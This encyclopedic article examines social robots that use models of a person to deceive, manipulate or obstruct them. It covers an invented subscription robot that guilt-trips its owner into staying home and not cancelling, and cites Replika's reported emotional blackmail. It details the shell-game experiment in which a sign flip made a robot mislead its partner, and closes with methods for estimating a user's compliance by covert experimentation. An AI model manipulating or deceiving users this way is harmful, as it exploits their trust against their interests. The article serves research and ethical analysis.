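# Robots that use their knowledge of a person to deceive or obstruct them

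## What it means for a robot to use its knowledge of a person against them

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or other social signals. Firms and laboratories develop them as companions, tutors, exercise coaches and carers, and researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) study how people and robots behave towards each other. To help somebody well, a robot needs a model of that person, meaning stored or computed information that lets it predict her goals, preferences, habits, emotions or responses. Engineers call it personalisation when a robot changes its behaviour based on a model of one user. The same predictions could in principle help a robot to mislead or obstruct her. The questions here are how much they do help, and whether a robot could act maliciously without them.

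In an invented example, a woman lives alone with a companion robot. After some months, it has recorded that she usually follows its suggestions and that she dislikes disappointing it. The manufacturer rents the robot out by monthly subscription and has tuned its software to maximise hours of use and renewals. When she puts on her coat to visit a friend, the robot says quietly that it had been looking forward to their evening and suggests that she go tomorrow instead, so she stays home. A month later she opens the cancellation page, but closes it when the robot tells her that it would miss her. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, point to similar behaviour in recorded conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot that used emotional blackmail to keep users talking and to sell them upgrades.

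This kind of harm requires four things. The robot needs a model of the person, which here is the two stored facts. It needs an objective, meaning the rule or number it uses to rank the outcomes it predicts, and that objective must conflict with her interests. Here the objective is hours of use, which go up when she stays in, even though she would have been better off seeing her friend. The robot also needs a means of acting, which here is its voice but could also be its body blocking the hallway. Finally, she has to respond, because if she laughs and leaves, the robot has only attempted the harm.

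A robot can easily have some of these parts without the others. If it had the same two facts but a different objective, it could use them to get her to take her tablets. A robot with the commercial objective but no model of the person could plead with every customer in the same words, and some would presumably give in, so the case does not settle whether a robot must know a person's weaknesses to harm them effectively. The discussion below follows the four parts, from what a robot can learn about someone, to the algorithms that choose an act, to the experiments on how people respond.

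Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), asks whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which Cyrano writes another man's love letters and Roxane falls for a suitor who does not really exist. In the subscription case, the signals serve the manufacturer's motives. Danaher allows that a very sophisticated machine might instead learn to deceive as a step towards some more general goal that nobody connected with deception.

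### Deception, manipulation, obstruction and malice

Deception means giving someone a false impression through words, movement or appearance. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) reviews 16 experiments on the subject, including one in which the robot denied its own mistakes and blamed its human partner. A robot can also deceive with a true statement. If a companion robot truthfully tells its owner that the buses are running late, when it has every indication that she plans to walk, it is using an irrelevant truth to distract her. A robot with an out-of-date timetable might also give her a false belief, by telling her the wrong departure time, but writers disagree about whether this is deception. Deception does not have to work against the person. *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (TED_HRI Workshop organisers, 2026) treats controlled, "prosocial"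 deception as something to design for, provided it respects people's autonomy and well-being.

Manipulation is steering someone's choice by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, with or without a false statement. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, tried to sway people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one version it said that using its guess "would make me happy". That sentence gives no information about the jelly beans, and if it sways the listener, it does so through their reluctance to let the robot down. In another version NAO reported what its computer vision system had counted. If a robot says this and really has counted, it is an honest persuader. It is also programmed to seek compliance, but it gives the listener evidence to weigh. An honest persuader may even use what it knows about a person, for instance by reminding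 its owner that she had told it she wanted to get out more.

Obstruction is preventing or delaying what a person is trying to do, physically or by other means. The companion robot would obstruct its owner if it rolled into the hallway whenever she reached for her keys, or if it took ten minutes to process a one-minute cancellation. A robot stuck in a doorway delays her just as much, but nothing in its objective makes delaying her preferable to letting her leave. The two cases can look identical to an observer. In the field study *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a researcher with a remote control drove an urban robot to a spot, staged a difficulty there, and restored the robot's movement once passers-by had helped it.

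Malice is the hardest of the four to attribute to a machine. It means seeking to harm someone for its own sake, rather than for gain or by accident. A companion robot would be malicious if its objective counted its user's bad evenings as good in themselves, so that it would give up hours of use to spoil them. The subscription robot is not malicious, because her lost evening is a by-product of seeking revenue. Nor is a robot that plays a game against her to win. It needs her to lose, but it has no reason to make the loss more painful or to keep hurting her after the game. Observers who see only one round may well call such an opponent spiteful. To tell the difference, they would have to give it a choice in which hurting her brings no advantage and see what it does.

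### What a robot can deceive someone about

Danaher sorts robotic deception into three types by its content. In *external state deception*, the robot misleads someone about the outside world, as when a diagnostic robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. In *superficial state deception*, it suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals one that it has. His example is a robot that turns its eyes away from a person while a hidden camera keeps filming. A companion robot could deceive its user in all three ways. It could invent a rainstorm, claim to miss her, and conceal that it keeps a record of which tone of voice makes her stay. The record is the most relevant here, because a model of a person that the person does not know about is itself a hidden state.

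Danaher also condemns hidden state deception the most. He borrows the idea of "thick" relations from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. These are relations, such as family and friendship, that are held together by shared history and a sense of belonging and carry duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that a companion robot can build enough shared history with its user to owe her loyalty, and that it betrays her when it conceals a capacity that works against her. The makers cannot excuse this by saying that the robot was loyal to them, because they are not part of its relationship with the user.

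Danaher is much more lenient about a robot's professed feelings. He defends a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. Since nobody has direct access to anyone else's inner states, people judge whether a partner's affection is real by how the partner behaves, and Danaher sees no reason to apply a stricter test to a robot. If its signals of affection are complete and consistent, its user is warranted in taking them as genuine, and a sad voice is not a lie merely because it comes from a loudspeaker. This claim about evidence leaves open whether the robot feels anything. Sherry Turkle, a critic he discusses at length, holds that simulated feeling is never feeling, so for her the sad voice is misleading from the start. The reply *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* (2023) objects that he presents the theory as an ethical one but does not address whether such signals are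 right or wrong.

The disagreement matters less for the companion robot than it seems to. Danaher's own test is consistency, and he writes that a robot may be a "false friend" if it signals affection on some occasions and acts against its user's interests on others. Sætra raises a more serious difficulty in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* (2020), which describes "partial deception", where people empathise with a machine, or hesitate to hurt it, while knowing that it is a machine. If that is right, the owner could close the cancellation page without believing that the robot will miss her, and a reminder that it has no feelings may not help her much. According to Esposito and colleagues, Sætra also rejects the distinction between superficial and hidden states, because people infer hidden states from superficial ones.

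Ordinary people react differently to Danaher's categories, at least when they read about them in stories. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave 498 adults one of three short stories. A care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon (external); a cleaning robot secretly filmed a guest in a rented house (hidden); a robot in a shop complained of feeling sore while it helped carry a couch (superficial).

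| Kind of deception in the story | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Mean approval (−100 to +100) |
|---|---|---|
| External state | 62.4 | +22.7 |
| Superficial state | 60.4 | −39.3 |
| Hidden state | 78.3 | −74.6 |

The researchers also asked whether anyone else in the story had engaged in deception. Of the 161 people who read about the secret filming, 111 named the owner or manager of the property, which in effect answers the Cyrano question. The ranking calls for caution because each kind of deception had only one story, and the stories differed in motive as much as in content. The external lie was meant kindly, while the hidden camera was used for spying. Approval would very probably have looked different if the external lie had been the diagnostic robot's sales pitch. The participants were also judging robots they had read about, not robots they lived with.

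### Whether deception needs an intention

The robot ethicists Amanda and Noel Sharkey, on whose work Babel and colleagues draw, argue that deception can occur without anyone intending it. They focus on the deceived person. Somebody who believes that a robot cares about her has a false belief produced by the robot's look and behaviour, whatever its designers intended. Similarly, birds avoid an edible butterfly because it has the markings of an inedible one, although nobody intended to deceive them. A more telling example is the use of baby dolls in dementia care. Some people with dementia come to believe that the doll their carers gave them is a real infant and give up their own bed for it, although the manufacturer had only designed a children's toy. The Sharkeys hold that deception is wrong because it harms individuals and society, and that good motives do not change this.

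Other writers include intention in their definition of deception. Babel and colleagues define it as a deliberate act to change someone's beliefs towards something known to be untrue, though elsewhere in the paper they count some humanlike design as deception whether or not the designer intended it. Esposito and colleagues hold that a robot "cannot technically deceive" and can only be an instrument of deception. They accept that robots often mislead people unintentionally, but their review covers only behaviour that somebody programmed on purpose. Danaher takes an intermediate position. His definition requires that the misleading signal serve some ulterior end of the robot or a third party, but not that anyone consciously willed the false belief. Under this definition, the outdated timetable is an error rather than deception.

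The Sharkeys and Esposito and colleagues agree that people, never the robot, are responsible for deception, but they disagree about whether someone must have meant to mislead. The difference matters in the subscription case. If a designer wrote the line about missing her to stop cancellations, the intention is plain. But software trained on renewals might instead have settled on a sad tone because subscribers who heard it stayed. The company would then have intended the renewals without ever considering the false impression. It would pass a strict intention test, and would pass more easily the less its engineers examined what the software had learned, which is a flaw in the test. It seems better to use the word "deception" broadly, accept that it then covers some honest mistakes, and state for each robot who, if anyone, intended the false impression.

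### How researchers study this, and who is operating the robot

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. A participant, often a university student, plays a memory game, does exercises or drives in a simulator with a robot. The researchers vary one feature of the robot's behaviour, such as whether it apologises or which hint it gives, and compare the groups. They measure what people do (accept a suggestion, donate money, complete more repetitions) and ask them afterwards how trustworthy or intelligent the robot seemed. Sample sizes ranged from 14 to 1,565 in the 16 experiments that Esposito and colleagues reviewed, which had 2,663 participants in total.

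In many HRI experiments, a hidden human operates a robot that participants believe is autonomous. This method, called Wizard of Oz, is itself a form of superficial state deception. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) recounts that the human originally stood in for the parts of a system that engineers could not yet build, and that engineers then replaced the human piece by piece with code until no operator was needed. The paper argues that HRI has largely lost sight of replacing the operator, and that hidden operators now supply abilities that are difficult or impossible to implement, including theory of mind, the capacity to work out what another person believes and wants.

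*Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) suggests that researchers ran such studies loosely. Of 54 experiments published between 2001 and 2011, 90.7% limited what the wizard, the robot's human operator, could make the robot do, but only 11% limited what the wizard could recognise. Most operators therefore chose from a fixed set of robot actions while using their full human understanding of the participant. Only 3.7% of the experiments reported measuring the wizard's errors. These figures are old, and the wizard no longer has to be a person. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) describes experiments in which a large language model takes the operator's place to conduct persuasive conversations.

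Evidence that a robot can use its own knowledge of a person against them has to come from a system that builds the model of the person and chooses the act itself. Many of the best-known experiments with human participants did not use such a system. If a hidden operator notices that a participant hates to disappoint the robot and makes the robot sigh, the knowledge of the person is the operator's. The experiment can still show that the sigh works on people, but not that a robot could have discovered the weakness or picked the moment. A prewritten script has the same limitation, because the programmer chose the line before the participant came into the room.

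## The shell-game experiment: the same robot made helpful, competitive and aggressive

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield tested a robot that had no hidden operator. It predicted where its partner was going and what each of its own possible actions would lead to, then chose an action itself. As first programmed, it helped the partner win a game. After Vanderelst and Winfield changed a single line of code, it competed with the partner for the prize, and after they changed the same line again, it pointed the partner to the wrong answer. They didn't change the rest of the program, including the part that predicted the partner's behaviour. They released a first version of the paper as a preprint in 2016 and presented the work in 2018 at a conference on AI and ethics in New Orleans.

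The experiment acts out a story about a woman playing a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and takes bets on which cup it is. Her robotic assistant, Walter, can see the ball with its X-ray vision. Walter points out the correct cup and stops her whenever she is about to choose a wrong one. To do this, Walter must also predict that she will choose the cup it points to, and represent in some way that she likes winning money and dislikes losing it.

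In the laboratory, a second robot took the woman's place. Both robots were NAOs, 60 cm tall. The red one stood in for the human (the "stand-in") and the blue one played Walter (the "assistant"). The arena measured 3 by 2.5 m and had two marked spots that served as response buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. Pressing the correct button counted as a reward, and pressing the other counted as a penalty. At the start of each trial, only the assistant received the location of the correct button, which was its equivalent of X-ray vision. The experimenters set which button the stand-in would head for. The assistant began each trial standing between the two buttons, according to Winfield's (2016) blog post *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*.

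Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets 30 times a second. A desktop computer used these positions to control the robots, so they did not have to find each other with their own sensors.

### A design first built to prevent harm

The assistant's software came from earlier work on robots that protect people. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an experiment in which a small robot simulated the outcome of each action it could take while another robot, again standing in for a human, approached a hole. The robot diverted a single "human" every time. When two were in danger, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

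Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, then applied the idea to NAO robots in an arena of the same size. They programmed one robot (the "Asimov robot" below) to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, putting the human's safety first, obedience second and its own safety third. When the stand-in ordered this robot to one spot and then walked towards a dangerous one, the robot went to intercept the stand-in and then carried out the order.

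They placed the simulating and scoring in a separate module, the Ethical Layer, which checks possible actions before the robot carries them out. They did this partly so that engineers could inspect the robot's ethics independently of the rest of its controller. It also made the later shell-game experiment easy, because changing the robot's objective requires changing only the scoring. The paper appeared after the shell-game preprint, but the preprint already refers to the Ethical Layer as previous work. Winfield's interest in these robots is mainly scientific. In his contribution to Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, he asks what machinery a robot needs to behave ethically, and he is convinced that the machinery must include a way to represent other agents and predict the consequences of everyone's actions.

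### How the assistant selects an action

About once a second, the Ethical Layer generates the same five possible actions for the assistant: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, or pointing to the left or right button. It predicts where each action would leave the two robots and scores the results. The helpful robot therefore also evaluates the misleading gesture at every cycle, and rejects it only because of its score.

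To predict the outcomes, the assistant has to infer where the stand-in is going. It measures the angle between the stand-in's direction of movement and a straight line to each button, and takes the button with the smaller angle as the goal. The Asimov robot used the direction of the stand-in's gaze instead.

The assistant then extends both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If an action would bring the two within 0.5 m of each other, it predicts that both will stop there, because both run a program that avoids obstacles. If they stay further apart, it predicts that each will reach its goal. If the assistant points to a button, it predicts that the stand-in will give up its current goal and go to that button.

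Each action now has a predicted outcome, which consists of two final positions, one for each robot. The assistant converts each position into a score between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the robot's final distance from the *wrong* button in metres, β is 10 and t is 0.25. The curve is S-shaped. A robot that ends up 0.25 m from the wrong button scores one half, and the score falls quickly below that distance and rises quickly above it. The exact values of β and t matter little. Vanderelst and Winfield used the same values for the Asimov robot, called them arbitrary and reported that others gave similar results.

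The formula also comes from the Asimov robot, for which d was the distance from a dangerous place. This is why the shell-game score rewards a player for staying away from the wrong button but not for reaching the correct one. A player who stops half a metre short of the correct button wins nothing but still scores well.

At this point the assistant has two scores for every action, one for the stand-in (written q_h, for "human") and one for itself (q_e, for "ethical robot"). A single line combines them into the number that the assistant maximises, and this is the line that the researchers changed:

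- In the helpful robot, which the paper calls ethical, q = q_h. Only the stand-in's outcome counts.
- In the competitive robot, q = q_e. Only the robot's own outcome counts. The preprint calls this robot "egoistic".
- In the aggressive robot, q = −q_h. The worse the outcome for the stand-in, the better the action scores.

The assistant carries out the action with the highest total, but only if the highest and lowest totals differ by more than 0.2. The minus sign reverses the order of the actions without changing this difference, so the aggressive robot acts in exactly the same situations as the helpful robot would.

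### A worked example

Suppose the buttons are 1 m apart. The assistant stands between them and a little behind, 0.7 m from each, while the stand-in approaches from the other side, starting 1.5 m from each. The assistant walks faster, as the Asimov robot did, and can reach either button before the stand-in. These distances are assumptions, but the formula and its constants are the published ones.

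A stand-in that reaches the correct button ends up 1 m from the wrong one. The exponent is then −10 × (1 − 0.25) = −7.5, which gives a score of about 0.999. On the wrong button the distance is 0, the exponent is +2.5 and the score is about 0.076. If the assistant gets to the wrong button first, the stand-in stops half a metre short of it and scores about 0.924. The full list looks like this:

| Assistant's action | Stand-in's score if it is heading for the wrong button | Stand-in's score if it is heading for the correct button | Assistant's own score |
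|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.076 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0.076 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 0.924 | 0.999 | 0.076 |
| Point to the correct button | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.989 |

When the stand-in is heading for the wrong button, the helpful robot points to the correct one, because no other action gives the stand-in 0.999. Its second-best action is to stand in the way, which saves the stand-in from the penalty. The competitive robot uses only the last column and walks to the correct button. The aggressive robot's best available total is −0.076, which it can get by doing nothing, walking to the correct button or pointing to the wrong one. The stand-in is already about to lose, and none of these three actions would prevent that.

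If the stand-in is heading for the correct button, the aggressive robot's only good option is to point to the wrong one, which scores −0.076. Every other option scores about −0.999. Blocking the stand-in gains it nothing, because the formula gives nearly the same score whether a player has reached the correct button or is stuck half a metre away. The competitive robot again walks to the correct button, which now puts it in the stand-in's way. The helpful robot has three equally good options, because the stand-in does equally well whether it does nothing, points to the correct button or walks to the wrong one.

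The methods section gives no rule for ties. The real robot did nothing in both tied situations, so the code presumably defaulted to standing still in a tie. The 0.2 threshold cannot explain this, because the highest and lowest totals on the list differ by about 0.92 in both cases.

The Asimov robot had a different threshold. Its best action had to beat the next best by 0.2, which kept it from switching back and forth over small, noisy differences. That rule would make a robot stand still in a tie, but in this example it would also immobilise the competitive robot, which raises its score by only 0.01 by walking to the correct button instead of staying put. The published rule, combined with a preference for inaction in ties, fits the behaviour of all three robots.

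### What the robots did

Vanderelst and Winfield tested each of the three robots both when a stand-in headed for the correct button and when it headed for the wrong one. They show the paths from three runs in each of these six conditions.

The helpful robot left the stand-in alone when it was going the right way. When the stand-in was going the wrong way, the robot waved its arms to point out the correct button, and the stand-in changed course and went there.

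The competitive assistant went to the correct button every time. If the stand-in was heading for the same button, it stopped because the assistant was in its path. If the stand-in was heading for the wrong button, the assistant ignored it and let it take the penalty.

The aggressive robot never went to the correct button. When the stand-in approached that button, the robot pointed to the other one, and the stand-in turned and lost. When the stand-in was already heading for the wrong button, the robot did nothing. Vanderelst and Winfield explain that the robot stayed away from the correct button because its own gain did not motivate it. That explains why it had no reason to go there, but not why it chose to do nothing instead, since both actions score equally when the stand-in is already losing. An unstated rule for breaking ties must have decided between them.

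In Danaher's terms, the aggressive robot's pointing is external state deception, a false signal about which button is correct. Its inaction in the other condition serves the same objective but sends no false signal. The programmers intended the stand-in to lose when they wrote the minus sign, and they included pointing to either button among the robot's possible actions. But they did not instruct it to point to the wrong button whenever the stand-in approached the correct one. Unlike a robot that recites a misleading line from a script, it arrived at that behaviour by comparing predicted outcomes.

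The competitive robot obstructed the stand-in although none of its objectives favoured obstruction. Its total contains no term for the stand-in's outcome, and it would have walked to the same button in an empty arena. The aggressive robot comes closer to malice as defined above, because it ranks the stand-in's loss as good in itself and passes up the reward. This describes how the robot ranks outcomes and does not imply hatred or understanding. Vanderelst and Winfield write that true malice is probably found only in humans and the great apes.

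### How much the model of the partner contributed

The paper presents all three behaviours as uses of the same cognitive machinery. All three robots ran the same prediction software, but they did not depend on it equally. The competitive robot needed little more than the location of the correct button. Its prediction of the stand-in's path mattered only because a near collision could stop it on the way.

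The success of both the aggressive and the helpful robot in this game depended almost entirely on a simple prediction, that the stand-in would do what the robot suggested. Because the stand-in always obeyed, the aggressive robot could have pointed to the wrong button and won every trial without working out where the stand-in was heading. The helpful robot could likewise have pointed to the correct button in every trial. Inferring the stand-in's goal let both robots act only when they had to, which might matter a great deal with a real person who grows tired of advice or suspicious of it.

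### Limits of the experiment

No human took part in the experiment. The assistant robot predicted that the human's stand-in would go wherever the robot pointed, and the experimenters had programmed the stand-in to do so. The deception could fail through a mechanical fault or a tracking error, but not through distrust. A person might hesitate, or stop following the robot after losing once, so experiments with people are needed to show how often they comply.

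The researchers also wrote the partner's preferences in by hand. They built into the scoring formula the assumption that the stand-in wanted to avoid the wrong button, so the assistant did not discover this itself. Winfield (2018) reviews this line of work in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* and writes that the robots neither have nor model affective states. He describes their models of the stand-ins as "ballistic", meaning that the robot expects a stand-in to keep moving in the same direction at the same speed unless something gets in the way. He nevertheless calls the altered robot "mendacious", which is a fair word for what it signals, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the robot understood what its partner believed.

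Three runs per condition are enough to show that the program can produce each behaviour on physical robots, but too few to give a useful estimate of how often it would fail. The task was also easy, with a single partner and two possible goals. When Winfield and his colleagues gave a protective NAO robot two stand-ins to rescue at once, it set off towards one and then switched to the other in three of five trials. Winfield attributes this partly to the program re-evaluating the situation about once a second. Sharkey (2020), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, finds more broadly that robots researchers have described as ethical or minimally ethical work only in quite limited domains.

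The single-line change may not work on other designs. The abstract of the 2018 paper claims that the machinery of an ethical robot "can always be corrupted", but the experiment tests only one design, which keeps the whole objective in one place. Readers of Winfield's blog post raised this objection. One suggested spreading the ethics over several systems, including a separate processor that would shut down the motors if it predicted harm to a human, so that reversing one score would not be enough. Another proposed using the same evaluation to judge both whether an action is ethical and whether it is effective, so that anyone who reversed it would get a robot that was bad at causing harm. Neither reader tested the idea, but both proposals show that the change was easy partly because of this design.

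Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising", and they limit the claim about a single value to their own implementation. The basic result is indeed unsurprising, because a program that can find the best outcome for someone can find the worst one if its scores change sign, provided that its list of actions includes harmful ones. The physical experiment adds a concrete example, in which the robot with the reversed score tells a recognisable lie when the lie is useful. The experiment also unsettled Winfield. He had argued in his 2016 post that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018).

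For the question of personal knowledge, the experiment's most important limit is that the assistant had no information about any particular partner. In the story, Walter exploits its knowledge that the woman tends to accept its suggestions. The laboratory assistant instead had a fixed rule that applied to every partner and could not change with experience, so it would have treated a trusting player and a sceptical one the same way. A related experiment that Winfield describes went slightly further, because the robot adjusted its model in response to what its partner did. This protective robot called out "danger!", and if the stand-in replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified the stand-in from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on.

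## What a robot can learn about one person

The shell-game assistant's programmers specified by hand what its partner wanted. A robot that lives with someone can gather this information itself. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a robot's behaviour comes to fit its user. In customisation, the user chooses settings, such as the robot's voice. In adaptation, the robot responds to the situation, for instance by turning to face whoever is speaking, and need not keep any record of that person. In personalisation, the robot builds and keeps updating a lasting model of one individual. By these definitions, the shell-game assistant only adapted to its partner.

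Andriella and colleagues divide the life of a personalised robot into six phases:

- **Design.** Developers decide what the robot may observe, what it may infer, which behaviours it may change and what it should optimise.
- **Data collection.** The robot records stable characteristics such as the user's first language, behaviour ranging from a passing smile to a daily routine, performance on particular tasks, and explicit instructions.
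- **Modelling.** Software turns these records into preferences, habits and profiles, which describe broader traits such as age or personality.
- **Interaction.** The robot changes what it says and also its gaze, its timing and how close it stands.
- **Evaluation.** The robot checks whether its model still fits the user, and researchers check whether the user is better off.
- **End of life.** Somebody has to delete the model, archive it or pass it on.

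If the subscription robot measures its success in hours of use, its evaluation phase will count an evening on which it talks its owner out of a visit as a success and will not reveal a problem. Andriella and colleagues argue more generally that a system optimising for engagement is optimising for the outcomes through which manipulation works.

How much a robot can learn about someone depends on how long it spends with her and how many parts of her life it sees. A companion robot at home sees much of a person's life over a long time, so its model of her can become very detailed. This kind of model is also the hardest to keep reliable, because the data are so varied and the person changes. In the first days the robot has hardly any data, which engineers call a cold start, and it may rely on stereotypes about people of her age or sex.

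### Preferences

A robot can observe what someone chooses but not what she likes. To infer her preferences from her choices, it needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose what they value more, but not always. *Boltzmann-rational* is the technical name for a person who chooses in this way, and the formula is:

P(c | θ) = e^(β · r(c, θ)) / Σ e^(β · r(c′, θ))

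Here c is the option she chose, θ is a hypothesis about what she likes, and r(c, θ) is how much she would value c if θ were true. The sum in the denominator covers every option c′ she had, including c. The number β describes how consistently she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best one.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the formula to any feedback that can be described as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. This includes corrections. If a woman pushes a robot's arm away from her teacup, she has chosen that push over every other push she could have given and over not pushing at all, and the robot can work out which preferences would make that choice likely.

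Suppose the companion robot is unsure whether its owner prefers company or quiet in the evenings, and initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. It offers to call a friend or to play a film. If she prefers company, the call is worth 1 to her and the film 0. If she prefers quiet, the values are reversed.

She chooses the call. With β = 1, the formula gives this choice a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, if she prefers company, and about 0.27 if she prefers quiet. Bayes' rule multiplies each by the starting probability of 0.5 and divides by the total, so the probability that she prefers company rises to 0.73. Each further call multiplies the odds that she prefers company by e^β, and each film divides them by e^β.

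| Her choices so far | Probability that she prefers company, β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One call | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Three calls | 0.65 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| Three calls and one film | 0.60 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |

The table shows that the robot's certainty about her tastes depends heavily on β, the consistency it assumes in her choices. If it overestimates that consistency, it will be nearly certain of her tastes after one evening.

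The robot can also go wrong by misjudging which options she had. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) examines this error in robots that learn from demonstrations, which may overestimate what a person is physically able to show them. The same error can occur in the living room if the friend is on holiday. The owner will then choose the film whatever she prefers, so her choice is no evidence of her preference. A robot that doesn't know about the holiday will still lower the probability that she prefers company from 0.50 to 0.27.

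A robot that only watches a person will also have gaps in what it learns. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes human demonstrations as "informative but imprecise", because the robot can't investigate what it is unsure about, and its method uses them only to set the robot's starting probabilities. A robot that offers choices can reduce its uncertainty faster, but it may influence the answers. When the subscription robot pleads with its owner and she stays in, a simple preference learner will record that she likes staying in. The robot's plea has then produced evidence that seems to justify the next one. Andriella and colleagues describe this kind of feedback loop, in which people adjust to how a robot treats them and so confirm its model of them.

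### Habits

Habits are easier to learn, because a robot can check its prediction against what the person does next. Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026), in *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, do it largely by counting. Their system, GLOBE, stores each day as a sequence of activities and estimates the probability of the next one like this:

P(next activity | recent activities) = times it followed those activities / times anything followed them

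Suppose a robot has seen its owner eat dinner and then make a phone call on 24 evenings. If she put on her coat next on 18 of them, the robot predicts that she will do so again with a probability of 0.75. If it has never seen the full sequence of recent activities before, it drops the oldest activity and looks up the shorter sequence. GLOBE predicts which object the person will need in the same way, using separate counts for each activity. When the probability of the most likely object is below 0.5, it uses a large language model to choose among the leading candidates.

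Gonzalez and colleagues trained GLOBE on 65 days of activity in simulated households and tested it on another 10. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's predictions that are right with the share of actual events it predicts, and have a maximum of 1. GLOBE scored 0.80 for activities and 0.65 for objects. Counting alone, without the language model, scored 0.79 and 0.64 after about eight seconds of training. A rival system based on neural networks averaged slightly higher than GLOBE but took more than three hours to train. Modelling a person's routine therefore takes very little computing power once the robot has a clean record of it.

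Getting that record is harder. The simulated households follow crowdsourced routines, and GLOBE received the name of each activity as data. The team also tried the system on a real robot, which learned to bring coffee to someone working at a computer at 6 a.m. The robot recognised objects with its camera but still received the activity labels from outside. The team plans a study with human participants.

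A more serious problem appears when the robot acts on its predictions. Researchers usually test such systems by replaying a fixed record of someone's day and checking whether the predictions match. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, instead let the robot move objects around a simulated home, where a language model playing the user could accept each move, undo it or put the object somewhere else. Two earlier systems that had scored 0.63 and 0.68 on the fixed record scored 0.22 and 0.002 in the interactive test, and the second made far more work for the user than it saved.

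The drop has two causes. A wrong action leaves the home in a state the robot has never seen, which makes another mistake more likely, and useful help frees the person to do something other than what the record predicts. Patel and Chernova's own system, GAP, groups actions into goals such as making breakfast and learns from the user's reactions. It scored 0.39 with this simulated user and saved her 17.7% of her actions. A robot that knew the future but could act only one step ahead scored 0.62, so part of the gap to a perfect score comes from the test itself.

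A robot that used a person's routine to obstruct her would face the same difficulty, because once it had hidden her keys, her evening would no longer match its record of her past evenings. But obstructing her is easier than helping her, which requires bringing the right object at the right moment. To delay her, the robot may only need to know that she usually leaves at about seven.

### Emotions

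A robot can observe its owner leaving at seven, but not her sadness. Developers of emotion recognition software therefore need labels to stand in for people's actual emotions. They typically collect pictures of faces, recordings of voices or measurements of posture, and either have people label each example with an emotion or have actors pose the emotion. They then train a program to predict the label from features such as the shape of the mouth, the pitch of the voice or the angle of the shoulders. For a new face, the program returns a probability for each label.

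An accuracy figure for emotion recognition measures agreement with observers' labels. A program that agrees with observers 90% of the time about which faces look sad may do much worse at detecting sadness, because expressions do not map reliably onto feelings. People smile out of politeness and frown when they concentrate, and some hide distress well. Andriella and colleagues call gaze, hesitation, distance and emotional expression "highly ambiguous" signals, and warn that an early misreading can introduce an error into the model that is difficult to correct later. Patel and Chernova avoid the problem by treating hunger, fatigue and other internal states as hidden from the robot. GAP predicts the user's next goal without estimating them.

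Even a program that detected feelings fairly well would raise many false alarms about a rare feeling. To use invented figures, suppose that the owner is sad on 50 evenings out of 1,000, and that the program detects sadness on 80% of those evenings but also reports it on 10% of the others. It will report sadness correctly on 40 evenings and wrongly on 95, so only about 30% of its reports will be right.

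The unreliability of reading emotions from faces and voices offers less protection against manipulation than it might seem to. A robot has to know whether its owner is sad to comfort her, but to keep her at home it only has to know that she tends to give in when her voice sounds a certain way. It could learn this connection without any label for the feeling, and the connection could hold even if the "sad" voice were really a sign of tiredness. The objection that faces do not reveal feelings is a good reason to doubt a robot's claims to understand someone, but her expressions may still help it predict what she will do.

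### Readiness to comply

A robot can estimate a person's compliance, or how likely she is to follow its suggestions, by counting, as it would for habits. It records each suggestion, how it was made and whether she followed it. When there are few observations, a common correction is to add one to the number of accepted suggestions and two to the total. If the subscription robot's owner stayed in after 4 of 10 suggestions made in a neutral voice and 9 of 10 made in a sad voice, the estimates are 5/12 (0.42) and 10/12 (0.83).

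A result from twenty suggestions could easily be due to chance, though a robot that lives with someone could make that many within days. A harder problem is that it might have used the sad voice mostly on rainy evenings, when she would have stayed in anyway. To separate the effect of its voice from that of the weather, the robot would have to vary its tone independently of the circumstances, in effect experimenting on her without her knowledge.

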